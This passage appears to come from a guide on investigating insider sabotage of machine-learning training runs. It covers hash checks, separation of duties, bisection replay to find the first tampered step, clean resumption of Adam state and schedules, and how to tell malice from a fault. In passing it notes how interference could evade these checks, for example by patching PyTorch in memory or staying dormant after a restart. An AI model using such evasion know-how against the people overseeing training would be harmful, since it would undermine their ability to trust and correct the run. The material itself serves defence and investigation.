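Regularly comparing hashes of the installed files with those of a reference copy would reveal an insider's edits to PyTorch on a shared machine, but not a package that replaces PyTorch's functions in memory without changing the files. A short test before the run would also miss interference that starts later, so replay has to continue during the run.

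Separation of duties limits what one person can do. Anyone who can change the shared software environment should not be able to approve their own changes, choose which steps are replayed or edit the access logs, and someone else should control the verification machine. Each person should have their own account, which expires when they no longer need it, so that the logs help trace actions to individuals.

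### Finding the first bad step

Once a check fails, the owner needs to know when the interference began. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The owner replays the interval after step 50,000 on trusted software. If the interval fails the check, the interference began there or earlier, and if it passes, the interference began later. Each replay halves the remaining range, so seven replays are enough to find the first bad interval among 100, using 7 per cent of the run's computation.

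This shortcut, called bisection, assumes that interference continues once it has started. If interference comes and goes, a clean interval in the middle does not rule out interference in earlier ones, and the owner has to replay every interval. That takes as much computation as the original run but can finish sooner, because each interval starts from a saved state and many machines can work at once. A false result makes the bisection search the wrong half, so the decisive checks are worth repeating.

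Bisection is more reliable with two complete histories. Two exactly repeatable runs from the same checkpoint agree until the first altered step and almost always differ afterwards, even if the interference soon stops. Srivastava and colleagues use this to search a tree of hashes for the first difference. Arun and colleagues save 20 checkpoints, find the first one that differs, then rerun the stretch leading up to it with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and keep narrowing the search in this way. The reruns add less than 6 per cent to the original computation.

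An owner can do the same inside the bad interval by running the suspect program and a trusted one side by side on an isolated machine. The owner can locate one step among 1,000 with about ten comparisons. This works only if the interference happens again, and code that reacts to the run's earlier history may stay inactive after a restart.

### Resuming from a clean checkpoint

The owner should copy the affected disks, packages and logs before repairing anything, because a clean installation destroys evidence. The run can then continue from the last checkpoint before the first bad interval, but on rebuilt machines, since the old software would repeat the damage.

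The restored state has to be complete. If only the parameters are restored, Adam's averages start again from zero and the first update moves every parameter by the full learning rate, more than four times the typical amount when successive gradients are unrelated. If the program resets the averages but keeps the old step count, Adam's correction for the zero start has no effect, and the first update is 3.2 times the learning rate at the default settings. Running a few hundred batches to fill the averages without changing the parameters avoids both problems. The learning-rate schedule should return to the checkpoint's step, since resuming at the lower rate that the damaged run had reached would change the parameters too little for the run to recover.

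If the owner feeds the resumed run the same batches as before, it provides the controlled comparison that was missing. The gap between the two loss curves measures how much the interference raised the loss, apart from the small effect of rounding.

If every clean checkpoint is gone, the owner may still be able to recover the run by continuing from the damaged model with trusted software and a raised learning rate. This largely worked for Pawlak's networks after they had trained on blurred images. Nobody has tested it on a large model after deliberate sabotage, and the owner would have to compare the result with a forecast to know whether the damage was gone.

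### Telling malice from a fault

Once tests on healthy machines have ruled out a hardware fault, the owner can check whether a suspicious file was in use by recomputing a bad step twice on an isolated machine, once with the original file and once with the suspect one. If only the suspect file reproduces the recorded parameters, that is strong evidence that its code ran during that step. Nobody has published such a test in the ByteDance dispute.

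Proving that code caused the damage does not prove that anyone intended it. The clipping mistake in the BLOOM run affected only some copies of the weights and left the loss looking normal, so damage that is selective and hard to notice can still be accidental. An honest mistake usually comes from a recorded change with an author, a stated purpose and often a review. Code that reports a false gradient norm, or activates only on certain colleagues' jobs, is much harder to explain as a mistake. Access records can link the change to an account, but investigators still need evidence of who made it, because a colleague or an intruder may have used that account.
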